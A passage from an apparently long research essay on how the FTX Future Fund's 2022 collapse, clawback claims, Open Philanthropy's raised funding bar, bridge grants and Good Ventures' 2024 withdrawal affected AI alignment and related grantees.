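| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M | 119 |

The money columns don't quite add up because the fund rounded each figure. Kahn (2022) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that awards had reached $160 million by 1 September. Most of the increase since June was probably already planned then, as staff expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon.

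The whole team resigned at once in November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Reynolds (2022) dates the resignation to Thursday 10 November in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, but the post is timestamped 02:04 on 11 November because of time zones. FTX filed for bankruptcy on the 11th.

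### Who received the small grants

AI work received 29% of the fund's grants but only 15% of its money. Grants of $500,000 or more, of which there were 41, made up $109 million of the fund's $132 million in grants. The 119 grants under $50,000 came to about $2 million, an average of roughly $17,000. Dollar totals therefore indicate almost nothing about how many people the collapse affected.

Nearly all the small grants, and 60 of the 76 AI grants, came through regranting. The fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. More than 60 others had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form. Staff screened each proposal mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. Beckstead (2022) explained in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that such a small team could hope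 to meet its spending targets largely by relying on regrantors and outside advisers.

This design could reach people whom other funders missed. A regrantor could back someone they knew personally without a long application, and could make grants too small to justify much staff time at a large foundation. The scheme also favoured new projects over established organisations that already had effective altruist funding, according to a summary of Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022), *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*. By contrast, the fund expected that the best grants chosen by its staff would mostly have found money anyway. Some regrantees surely had an alternative, since the Long-Term Future Fund was already making similar grants to newcomers, but nobody has published figures on how many had another offer.

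The fund also paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed the projects their grants had started. The Future Fund was therefore the natural next funder for a successful regrantee. When it collapsed, many regrantees lost both their current funder and their most likely next one.

Some accounts give much larger totals for AI. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists $30 million earmarked for AI safety and another $500 million for the AI company Anthropic. The $500 million was an investment separate from the fund's grants. The difference between $20 million and $30 million may come from later awards or a broader definition of AI safety. The fund's effective altruism category, worth $34 million in June, could easily have included some projects that train or support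 AI safety researchers.

A single $5 million grant makes up a quarter of the $20 million. This is apparently the grant to Ought, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for reasoning. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* lists the Ought grant among FTX's donations.

### Promised money that never came

The people with the least warning had planned around grants that had not yet arrived. Howcroft (2023) reported one such case for Reuters in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*. Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, after winning a $158,000 Future Fund grant. He needed about £27,000 a year for tuition and £18,000 to live on. The money had not come by November, but he expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill.

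After the collapse, Kettnaker's college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February, less than twelve weeks after the bankruptcy. His topic was not obviously alignment, and he had not given up his place for good, so the case doesn't count as attrition from the field. But it shows how quickly a student with no reserve funds can lose a promising start when the university requires its fees.

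Reuters found that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had been awarded grants of more than $100,000 each, and that university-linked projects had been awarded more than $13 million in total. It did not establish how much of this the fund had paid. In some cases, that may have depended on paperwork. In comments on the launch announcement, staff at several American universities asked for the foundation's address or proof of its charitable status, which they needed to process proposals. A researcher at a slow institution could easily have been waiting in November for money that an independent researcher had received in the summer.

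Long grants protected recipients less than their length suggested, because funders often pay in instalments. Outside AI, the news organisation ProPublica had a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation. It received the first instalment in February 2022, and after the collapse it learned that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold. Such a recipient loses the future money and may also have to return what it has already received.

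### Paid, and then asked to pay it back

American bankruptcy law allows clawbacks so that a failed company's creditors share what is left more fairly. Grantees most feared a rule, described by Reuters, that payments made in the 90 days before the filing could be clawed back. For FTX, that window opened on 13 August 2022.

Grants made before August were also at risk of clawback. A separate provision covers transfers made with intent to defraud creditors, and it reaches back two years, which covers the Future Fund's whole existence. A 1998 law protects some charitable gifts from clawback, but it applies only to gifts by individuals. A commenter on Habryka's account of one clawback claim also pointed out that the law doesn't cover donations made with intent to defraud creditors.

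The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to bring a claim. A researcher who received a year's salary in September 2022 could either spend money they might later owe or leave it untouched until late 2024, which would give them no runway. About a dozen recipients of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted Mark Felger, a lawyer Reuters interviewed. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, and many planned to wait and see. Another grantee, who had received more than $150,000, was already trying to return it.

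Repaying was easiest for organisations that had not spent the money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, had received $1.25 million. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set aside the full sum. It called the decision particularly straightforward in its case because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were ready to fill the gap. ARC returned the money in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX funds in a settlement.

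The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* gives the sum as $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX in 2022. The money for the repayment came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew of and approved the use, so the charities could promise new donors that their gifts would not go to the estate. GiveWell, which works on global health, repaid only part of the $1.5 million it had received from FTX through an intermediary. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less costs, and GiveWell paid $625,000.

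Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss alignment work, had the hardest time because it had already spent its grants. It had received about $4 million from FTX, and its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that by the time the exchange collapsed, Lightcone had spent almost all of this on the programmes FTX wanted to support. Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, a large fraction of its assets and cash. The estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer and filed a complaint, which also claimed a $1 million property deposit that Lightcone said it had never owned. The complaint lists six transfers, three from before the 90-day window.

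Lightcone also tried to raise money for a repayment from its two largest funders. Open Philanthropy declined to fund one, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing liabilities. Lightcone was in the red until about the third quarter of 2023. The dispute seems to have ended in a settlement, because the forum commenter CinnasVerses quotes a statement, apparently from Lightcone, that "Jaan" (presumably Jaan Tallinn) helped fund one. A clawback can therefore also harm a group's other donors, because money they might have given for research goes to a bankrupt company's creditors.

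The main danger for small grantees was uncertainty. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, which summarises a court-appointed examiner's 2024 findings, says the estate had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. That total probably includes the Effective Ventures settlement, in which case one organisation supplied nearly 40% of it. The estate's lawyers concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would probably cost more than it recovered. But Open Philanthropy's legal team knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and those people had no way to know which grants the lawyers would consider too small to pursue.

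Some claims may never have become public. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that in October 2023 the estate sought information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The outcome is unclear.

FTX left bankruptcy in January 2025 with enough money to pay its non-governmental creditors substantially more than the law normally required, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FTX Emerges from Bankruptcy Under $14+ Billion Plan* (2025). In hindsight, the creditors did not need most of the money that alignment groups set aside or returned. Nobody could have known that in 2022, though ARC said at the time that it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got everything back.

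### A higher bar for people FTX never funded

The collapse also hurt researchers who had never applied to the Future Fund, because other funders became harder to persuade. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding threshold the same month. Open Philanthropy had far more money, so its response mattered more.

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but in November 2022 it paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth while it worked out a new funding bar. It kept existing commitments, continued to consider urgent requests, especially small ones, and paid where a delay would have seriously disrupted core grantees. Its calls for applications stayed open, but it did not plan to evaluate most of the applications it received during the pause. It expected to ask many applicants to wait about a month and then to fund them within three months. Someone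 whose grant was about to end could still go a few months without pay.

Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, from early 2023, explains how it set the new bar. The staff began by ranking nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some grants by FTX-associated funders. They compared grants in pairs, basically asking which one they would make if they could make only one. Team leads ranked their own team's grants, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the exercise, merged the lists. The staff sometimes ranked the first and second million dollars to a project separately, when the first seemed much more valuable.

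They then worked out how much they could afford to spend each year. If capital earns a real return r and a funder wants to use it up in T years, the share of the initial capital it can spend each year is

c = r / [1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ].

A fund earning a 5% return can spend about 8% of its starting value each year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years. For a $1 billion fund, that is $80 million or $55 million a year, a difference Open Philanthropy did not consider huge. To be cautious, it assumed that longtermist work would receive 30–50% of its total funding, compared with about 30% up to then.

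Finally, the staff divided the ranked grants into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and compared the cost of stopping at each tier. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate. By dollars, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking from those 18 months was in tier 4 or better, and about 70% was in tier 5 or better. Open Philanthropy estimated that about 55% would have qualified under the new bar.

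Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, so the new bar would move money between projects rather than cut the total by 45%. If spending stayed flat and 55% of past grantmaking still qualified, the other 45% of the budget would be available for different grants, including grants to former FTX grantees and new applicants. Karnofsky still expected more groups than usual to lose their funding, though usually with time to plan. The figures also cover biosecurity and community building, so they do not show how alignment research fared.

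### How much of the higher bar was due to FTX

Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for raising the bar. FTX's collapse left more projects looking for money. Open Philanthropy's own capital had fallen over the year, partly because of the drop in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, though it warned that outsiders overestimated how much of the portfolio was in Meta. The longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's rate of spending were also both growing. The last two reasons would have raised the bar even if FTX had survived.

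Nobody has published a breakdown, but the method allows some inferences. The budget was not expected to shrink, so the fall in assets probably mattered mostly because it limited how much extra Open Philanthropy could spend on FTX's former grantees. The expected growth in applicants clearly mattered a great deal. Open Philanthropy thought good opportunities would grow faster than its capital for the next few years, so it set the bar to let its spending roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace. On the figures above, spending would have started at about 4% of capital a year, and at a 5% return the capital would have kept growing.

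Open Philanthropy could have absorbed more of FTX's former grantees at once, but it would have had to set a higher bar later. One reader urged it to do roughly that and to raise longtermist spending significantly for about a year. Another replied that FTX's approval did not prove a project deserved money, and that a three-month exit grant might be a better use of funds than keeping weak projects alive for years. Which view was right depended largely on whether new donors would appear. The later growth in Coefficient Giving's AI spending suggests that the caution had a real downside, though no one could have counted on that growth in early 2023.

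Someone with access to the ranked list could answer much of the question by removing the FTX grants, keeping the budget the same and seeing how far the bar drops. They could then put the FTX grants back and increase the budget to estimate the effect of the fall in assets. Several grantee organisations offered to have their own tiers published, but other readers worried that people would read a tier as a judgement of a whole organisation.

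### The missing follow-up

No one appears to have published a follow-up of all the Future Fund's grantees, or even of its AI grantees. The known cases come from organisations that issued statements and people who spoke to reporters. A newcomer who lost a $17,000 grant and took a software job would appear in neither group. It is therefore unknown what share of the 76 AI grants led to someone leaving alignment altogether, or how many recipients found another funder.

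The most useful comparison would be between people whose grants the fund approved in the same few weeks, some of whom had been paid by 11 November and some of whom had not. Even this comparison would need care. University researchers may be overrepresented among the unpaid because of slow paperwork, and they tend to have more to fall back on than independent researchers. Some of the unpaid received emergency grants from other funders, while some grantees who had been paid didn't spend the money for fear of clawback. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the surge of interest in AI that followed may have drawn people into alignment, or into company jobs, regardless of what happened to their grants.

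A researcher also could not rely on the fund's public grant pages alone, because they left out many grants and listed some that were never paid. Kahn lists $7.5 million pledged to Our World in Data, for example, but its trustees had turned the offer down after making their own checks. The estate's list of donations would be a better starting point for finding out who was paid.

The sample would still be small. Suppose 25 of the 76 AI grants had gone unpaid, and 40% of those recipients left alignment, compared with 20% of the others. The standard error of the difference would be about 11 percentage points, so even a doubling of the exit rate would fall just short of conventional statistical significance.

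The fund's short life also limits what we can learn from its collapse about dependence on a single funder. It lasted little more than eight months, which was too short to build a subfield whose members had relied on its money for years. Many of its larger grantees, such as ARC, predated it and had other donors. The regrantees who had just left a job or a degree to try alignment research were most like the members of a seeded subfield, but the least is known about them.

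## Bridge funding after November 2022

Other funders began offering bridge funding to the Future Fund's grantees within days of FTX's bankruptcy. Nonlinear, a small effective altruist nonprofit, opened its scheme on 13 November 2022, two days after the filing. It offered grantees less than $10,000 each, with an application form that took under ten minutes. The idea came from Fast Grants, which funded Covid research. The budget was small because the money came from Nonlinear's own people and other individual donors, and Nonlinear later closed applications and referred people to larger funders. Even $10,000 would have been less than a third of a year's tuition for the Cambridge PhD student who had to leave in February, though it was more than half the average of the Future Fund's small grants.

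Open Philanthropy opened its call on 16 November to affected grantees in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community building. People could apply if the Future Fund had not paid them in full, if they wanted to set its money aside for FTX's creditors, or if the collapse had disrupted their funding in another way, for example because they were expecting a regrant. They could apply even if they had plenty of runway. One applicant reported that the only new writing the form asked for was a description of at most 150 words, to go with whatever they had already sent to the Future Fund.

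The form was short, but Open Philanthropy judged applications by its usual standard of cost-effectiveness, with some allowance for the benefits of stability. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications because its bar was rising. It aimed to reply by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if the matter was not urgent, but borderline cases could take longer because it had not yet settled the new bar.

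A reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would insure grantees against clawbacks, which might cost little and spare people a lot of worry. A staff member said the organization did not expect to. Another commenter explained that such insurance can encourage lawsuits, because a claimant who would not sue a student with no money may well sue if someone richer will pay. Open Philanthropy instead let worried grantees apply for replacement money, which avoids that problem but costs the full amount of the grant even if the estate never makes a claim.

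The Survival and Flourishing Fund was about to distribute roughly $8 million in a regular round, but applications had closed on 30 August. It could still help through its Speculation Grants, which volunteers approve from their own budgets at any time of year. Tallinn doubled these budgets after the collapse. *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, a notice the fund published in December 2022, gives the combined budget of some 20 volunteers as about $10 million. Applicants had to be charities or be hosted by one, which excluded most independent researchers.

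The fund's regular evaluators later assess each Speculation Grant, and the volunteer's budget grows or shrinks with the result. Volunteers can therefore act without a committee and still have a reason to choose well. But a commenter pointed out that if the score for a single grant cannot fall below zero, a volunteer could expect to gain budget by funding a project that is harmful on average but has, say, a 10% chance of being by far the best in the round.

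| | Nonlinear | Open Philanthropy | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Under $10,000 each | No total or limit announced | About $10 million in all |
| Who could apply | Future Fund grantees | Affected grantees in three focus areas | Charities and projects they host |
| Speed | As soon as possible | Applicant's deadline, or about six weeks | Any time of year; no stated reply time |
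| Standard | Substantial help to the grantee | Usual standard, with weight for continuity | Each volunteer's judgement, assessed later |

None of the three appears to have published how many affected grantees applied or how many received money. Five months after Open Philanthropy's call, a reader asked how many grants it had led to, and no one has replied. Open Philanthropy published a total of $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, but not the number of recipients. If the average award was between $20,000 and $50,000, the money reached between 15 and 38 people. That is far fewer than the Future Fund's 119 small grants, though many of the recipients of those grants may not have needed help.

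Open Philanthropy lists awards to organisations separately, and some were much more than bridge funding. For example, it gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise. That award was nearly half the total for career transitions.

Other help included a round of AI safety microgrants announced on 14 November and a job-matching service for affected grantees announced a week later, both listed in the EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*.

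### The shortage of 2023

Bridge funding only works if there is longer-term money to follow it, and in 2023 that money was scarce. That summer John Wentworth, an alignment researcher with a Long-Term Future Fund grant, reported that alignment grantmaking had become limited by funding within the previous month or two. Grantmakers had long told him they ran out of promising people and projects before they ran out of money. Now he heard that a recent round, Lightspeed Grants, had received far more promising applications than it could fund. He thought grants to train and recruit newcomers now made much less sense.

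Wentworth relied mostly on word of mouth and didn't know whether the shortage would last. One reader doubted that it was real, because the Long-Term Future Fund's website showed $2 million in the bank. Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the fund who posts as Linch, replied that the fund had already promised some of that money and was giving out more each month than it received. Applications to the fund had also risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in 2023, so FTX's collapse was not the only cause of the shortage.

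Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, estimated that the fund needed $6.2 million over six months but would by default receive only about $700,000 from individual donors. (calebp is Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds.) Habryka, also a manager of the fund, said that many of the applications waiting for money came from people who had just been through MATS and wanted to continue research they had started there. These applications were urgent and better than usual. A training programme whose whole cohort finishes at once can evidently create a funding cliff, just as grants that all end together can.

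### A match meant to reduce dependence

Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of the fund's income in 2022, or about $3 million. In August 2023 it replaced its fixed grants with a six-month match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. It offered the same terms to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund for effective altruism community work. According to *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023), both sides wanted EA Funds to become visibly independent after the Future Fund's collapse, partly so that small projects would depend less on a single funder. The chairs of the two funds, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, were to step down.

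The match gave other donors a stronger reason to contribute, because their gifts were less likely to displace Open Philanthropy's. A $1,000 donation brought the fund $3,000, and the offer had a deadline. Open Philanthropy excluded the largest existing donors from the match because it wanted the fund to find new support. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. That was enough to spend about $550,000 a month, against a target of $1 million. The fund reached the limit of the match by 21 December.

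The match cannot explain all of this success, because the EA Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its identical offer by then. Matching also could not overcome some donors' objections. One reader said they would have given $300,000 to $400,000 if they hadn't worried that AI safety was really a front for advancing AI capabilities.

While it lasted, the match increased the fund's dependence on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy provided two thirds of the matched money, compared with 40% of the fund's income in 2022. Even if the fund had raised the full $6.2 million, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 56%. New donors might have stayed and lowered this share later, but they had a reason to leave, since their donations would buy only a third as much once the match ended.

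The match was also less generous than it looked to donors who valued Open Philanthropy's other work, because the money would probably have gone to other longtermist grants. If a dollar of those grants does v times as much good as a dollar in the fund, a matched dollar is worth

1 + 2(1 − v)

unmatched dollars. Linch gave two examples. If v is 0.9, the match makes a donation worth only 1.2 times as much, but if v is 0.1, it makes it worth 2.8 times as much.

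### What delay cost

In late August calebp guessed that $100 was as useful to the fund then as $140 would be in three months, or about $350 in six months, after the match had ended. The six-month figure mostly reflects the end of the match. With the match, a $100 donation in August gave the fund $300 to spend, and $350 is only 17% more than that. Because the match would still apply in three months, the 40% difference between $100 and $140 is a better measure of the effect of delay.

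This was mostly a gut impression, as calebp admitted. Linch would have put the cost even higher if the fund had waited until November to appeal for money, preferring an extra $10,000 in August to $20,000 in December. But Linch added that the public appeal changed the calculation, since other donors might now fill the gap.

Tyler Maule, a reader, objected that 40% in three months is 160% a year before compounding. He argued that if money was that scarce, regular donors should have given earlier or borrowed to give, and the fund could have borrowed against its expected income. He also wondered which recipients would prefer $10,000 now to $14,000 in three months. Daniel Eth, a guest manager of the fund, replied that extra money would pay for more grants, not larger ones. The estimate therefore compared the grants the fund was turning down in August with those it expected to turn down in November.

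Maule then suggested that the fund pay half of each grant at once and the rest after the winter donations came in. One of the fund's managers answered that people on three-month grants would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and that some would leave for universities or companies. Maule accepted that short grants were worse but still preferred supporting 14 researchers that way to paying ten in full up front. If more than four of the 14 had left, the fund would have ended up with fewer researchers than if it had paid ten in full and kept them all.

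There is only anecdotal evidence of how delays harmed applicants, which the 40% figure does not measure. JJ Hepburn wrote that his experience with EA Funds was a significant part of his decision to shut down AI Safety Support, though he did not say what had gone wrong. Another commenter planned to limit their safety work to a few hours a week while looking for highly paid work, and to donate the earnings.

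### Rescue or transition

Readers of Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* disagreed about whether to support the FTX Future Fund's projects until new donors appeared or to pay for about three months of transition. The shortage is relevant to that disagreement.

One commenter who supported rescue funding argued that an extra dollar should achieve more than usual, because the money had disappeared but the people, their ideas and the Future Fund's vetting remained. The commenter proposed asking the former Future Fund team which grants they were most enthusiastic about and planning to fund those, perhaps after further checks. The commenter also argued that a funder that expects its funding bar to fall later should lower it now, but accepted that a large unexpected loss must raise the bar somewhat. Another commenter thought effective altruism could keep spending at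 the 2022 rate if it was likely to produce more billionaires.

The main advocate of transition support expected a downturn of one to two years and doubted that some projects would ever find another funder. The advocate recognized that founders might be discouraged if nobody helped them when a funder failed, but worried more about a community knowingly supporting weak projects, and argued that if the bottom 20% of Future Fund projects were not worth funding, they should close.

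Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to find a new donor. Suppose a researcher costs $100,000 a year and their work does 70% as much good per dollar as the funder's next best grant. Three months of transition funding costs $25,000. A year of rescue funding costs $75,000 more, and since that money does 30% less good than the next best grant would, the loss is equivalent to $22,500. If the project's survival is worth $100,000 once a new donor appears, rescue is the better choice when the chance of finding one within the year is above 22.5%. If the wait is two and a half years, the loss is $67,500 and the chance must be above 67.5%.

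A project that received a year of rescue funding in November 2022 would have needed new money in late 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund was still short. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants didn't rise steeply until 2025. For work clearly below the funding bar, three months of transition money was therefore probably better than a year of rescue funding. The case for rescue is much stronger for work just below the bar, and for small groups whose members would be hard to bring back together. Open Philanthropy's call left room for both approaches, funding career transitions as well as a three-year university project.

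### Fast grants in 2026

Researchers who lose their funding in 2026 have more places to apply. They can try the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot Impact, whose turnaround averages under two weeks, or Manifund, which can make a grant in days if a regrantor is interested. As of February 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's page *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* listed about 40 people with combined budgets of roughly $20 million. Lightcone Commons is slower, with its first round's recommendations due two months after the deadline, but it plans four rounds a year.

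These sources could fund a small subfield for a while. Forty researchers at $80,000 a year cost $1.6 million for six months, and BlueDot and Manifund together expect to give $19 million in 2026. But neither sets money aside for funding cliffs, so the researchers would have to compete with other applicants. Their forty applications would also go to evaluators who might know little about such an obscure topic. Speculation Grants budgets average about $500,000 per volunteer, so funding the subfield for six months would take more than three volunteers' entire budgets.

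Fast grants could not replace Coefficient Giving's funding. BlueDot, Manifund, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Transformative AI Fund together expect to give $63 million in 2026. Even if they had spent none of it and dropped all their other applicants, that money plus $20 million from the Speculation Grants would cover about a third of what Coefficient expects to give in an average quarter. If Coefficient's funding collapsed, they would probably have less, because BlueDot relies partly on Coefficient's money.

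## The Good Ventures withdrawal of 2024 and its partial reversal

In June 2024 Good Ventures chose to stop funding several areas, even though it had plenty of money and planned to keep increasing its total giving. FTX's grantees, by contrast, had lost their funding because the donor ran out of money. Good Ventures said the exits affected less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also decided that, by default, it would not expand into new causes, at least in the near term. It told the affected grantees before the announcement.

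Good Ventures said it was withdrawing because its leaders had too little time. It had taken on many new areas within a couple of years, and they needed more attention than it had planned for. It now wanted fewer strategies, all of which its leaders believed in and had time to follow. It said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that the decision was "not reflective of the value" of the grantees' work. It accepted that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

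Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, gave other donors some reason to believe this, though they could easily discount it as a departing funder's politeness. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could matter morally, but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it, and he invited interested donors to get in touch. He apologised to grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. He also warned that his staff would have to set a higher bar for any grant that drew on Good Ventures' limited attention, so the change affected applicants outside the abandoned areas too.

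### A small cut for the funder

Habryka estimated that Good Ventures granted roughly $600 million a year through Open Philanthropy. Five percent of that, $30 million, would cover the full budgets of ten organisations spending $3 million a year each. His own organisation, Lightcone, spent about that much. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million in grants to Lightcone over two years, an average of $1.48 million a year. This was about half of Lightcone's annual spending and about 0.25% of Good Ventures' annual giving.

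Some groups depended on the money even more. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which tries to make the slaughter of farmed shrimp more humane, got 80–90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, according to its reply in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum thread from late 2024.

The percentages also leave out work that Good Ventures declined to start funding, and a large funder's decision not to enter a young subfield can matter as much as a decision to leave. Berger described digital minds as a potential new focus area, so a figure based on existing grants would barely reflect the loss of that expected money.

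### How far the limits reached

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas Good Ventures was leaving. Readers pieced together a partial one that included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. Moskovitz said in the discussion under Berger's post that he preferred to give less detail because people in the effective altruism community would use it to attack his decisions. But other donors can't fill a gap they don't know about, and one reader argued that people choosing between doing research and earning money to donate also need to know which areas the dominant funder won't fund.

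Habryka's list was longer and included anything politically right-leaning, as well as community building for the rationality movement, which grew up around the website LessWrong and took an early interest in AI risk. He also guessed that most grants had become impossible in three areas where Open Philanthropy had no active programme: broad public communication about AI, unless it matched Open Philanthropy's goals very closely; macrostrategy, the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future; and research on cooperation between agents that cannot communicate with or affect each other.

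Habryka's more serious claim was that the limits applied to whole organisations. He said that a group that did any work in an excluded area could lose funding for all its other work, however cost-effective that work was. He named Lightcone, some Czech community-building projects and two summer programmes for talented teenagers. He also said that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the policy to him, with occasional exceptions where the excluded work was a very small part of what a group did.

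In April 2025 he gave his explanation on a podcast, Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He said Moskovitz had become more concerned about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that projects then had to be *obviously* safe for it because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

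Moskovitz had already objected to this kind of explanation in 2024. (His comments now appear as anonymous because, as Aceso Under Glass notes, he has since deleted his forum account.) He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence were all more limited than money. Insect welfare, for example, cost little, but he was not convinced it was a better use of his attention than the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs, and such areas added up. He said the cuts fell where there was "low conviction + highest pain potential". In the comments under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* on LessWrong, one reader repeated his objection that the reputation story oversimplified his reasons. Another replied that Moskovitz had disputed particular misreadings but confirmed the general account.

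Moskovitz largely conceded that the limits were broad. He said he had first tried narrower cuts, but his impressions when he approved grants did not predict well enough how they would turn out. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough, and had needed to act in "broad strokes". He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it seemed to do good on balance.

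Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, later disputed a claim that Good Ventures rejected anything even slightly right of centre. He confirmed that it did not consider itself a suitable funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said the range of work it excluded was much narrower than claimed and not sharply defined. His side of Open Philanthropy had also helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the previous year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

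Habryka replied that Good Ventures probably still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue but gave no figure. Coefficient's 2025 totals imply a share of at most 80%, but they cover a later year and may include gifts that the other donors would have made anyway.

Moskovitz's own comments support the claim that some limits depended on an organisation's associations. The claim that a group could lose all its funding for any involvement in an excluded area rests mainly on Habryka's account of private conversations. He was well placed to hear about such a policy, but he is hardly neutral, because his organisation lost funding and he thinks the two funders' overall effect on the world is bad.

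The dispute also exposed a weakness of regranting. Moskovitz had proposed giving money to an independent body that could fund unusual projects, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for its choices. In San Francisco, he said, people blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney because a group he had funded in 2019 for unrelated work later backed the man. Regranting may therefore help a subfield whose donor lacks time for it, but it helps less if the donor doesn't want to be associated with the subfield.

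### Who found other money

The Navigation Fund, another foundation, replaced much of the lost animal welfare money within about six months. The table shows what the affected groups had reported by early 2025.

| Group and work | Replacement funding | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | Navigation Fund, through 2026 | None |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | Navigation Fund, at least through 2026 | None |
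| Rethink Priorities: insect welfare | Navigation Fund, through 2026 | None |
| Rethink Priorities: other invertebrates and wild animals | Nothing secure | None |
| Rethink Priorities: digital sentience | Some money, no long-term commitments | Close to it |
| Arthropoda Foundation: grants for insect sentience research | Part of the lost money | None |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Private donors and a reduced share from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Supports alignment researchers |

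None of these groups mainly does alignment research. Lightcone runs websites and a venue that alignment researchers use. Digital minds research partly overlaps with alignment. For example, one reader of Berger's post suggested paying misaligned AI systems to reveal their misalignment, which would require some idea of what those systems want.

The animal welfare groups found new funding quickly, but some of them replaced one dominant funder with another. The Shrimp Welfare Project's existing grant ran to the end of 2025, so the Navigation Fund's commitment gave it only about one extra year. All three Navigation Fund commitments could also end at the same time, which would leave several groups in a small field competing for money.

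Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. Its representative also thought it had lost significant funding for digital sentience, but called this speculative. Short-term interest in these areas remained, and the main worry was what would happen after a year or two.

Lightcone's case is better documented but harder to interpret, because its losses began before June 2024. Of the $2.96 million it received in 2023, Open Philanthropy designated $370,000 as an exit grant for work other than LessWrong and exploratory projects. Habryka says this decision came after six months of delays. The decision was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, which he had designed to help donors other than Tallinn give money away.

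One reader thought Tallinn was the natural person to fund that scheme, and Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's choice was not crazy. Still, the dominant funder had weakened one of the few attempts to make the field less dependent on it. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time and energy lost.

Lightcone cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million, starting in 2023. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb helped it survive that year with $1 million each. By late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank and could no longer get money from Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still supported it, but Tallinn and an associated fund had provided $1.7 million towards settling the FTX estate's clawback claim against Lightcone. In return, Tallinn expected to pay only half of any grants recommended to Lightcone until the withheld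 half added up to $1.29 million, which left Lightcone with less income to replace Good Ventures' funding.

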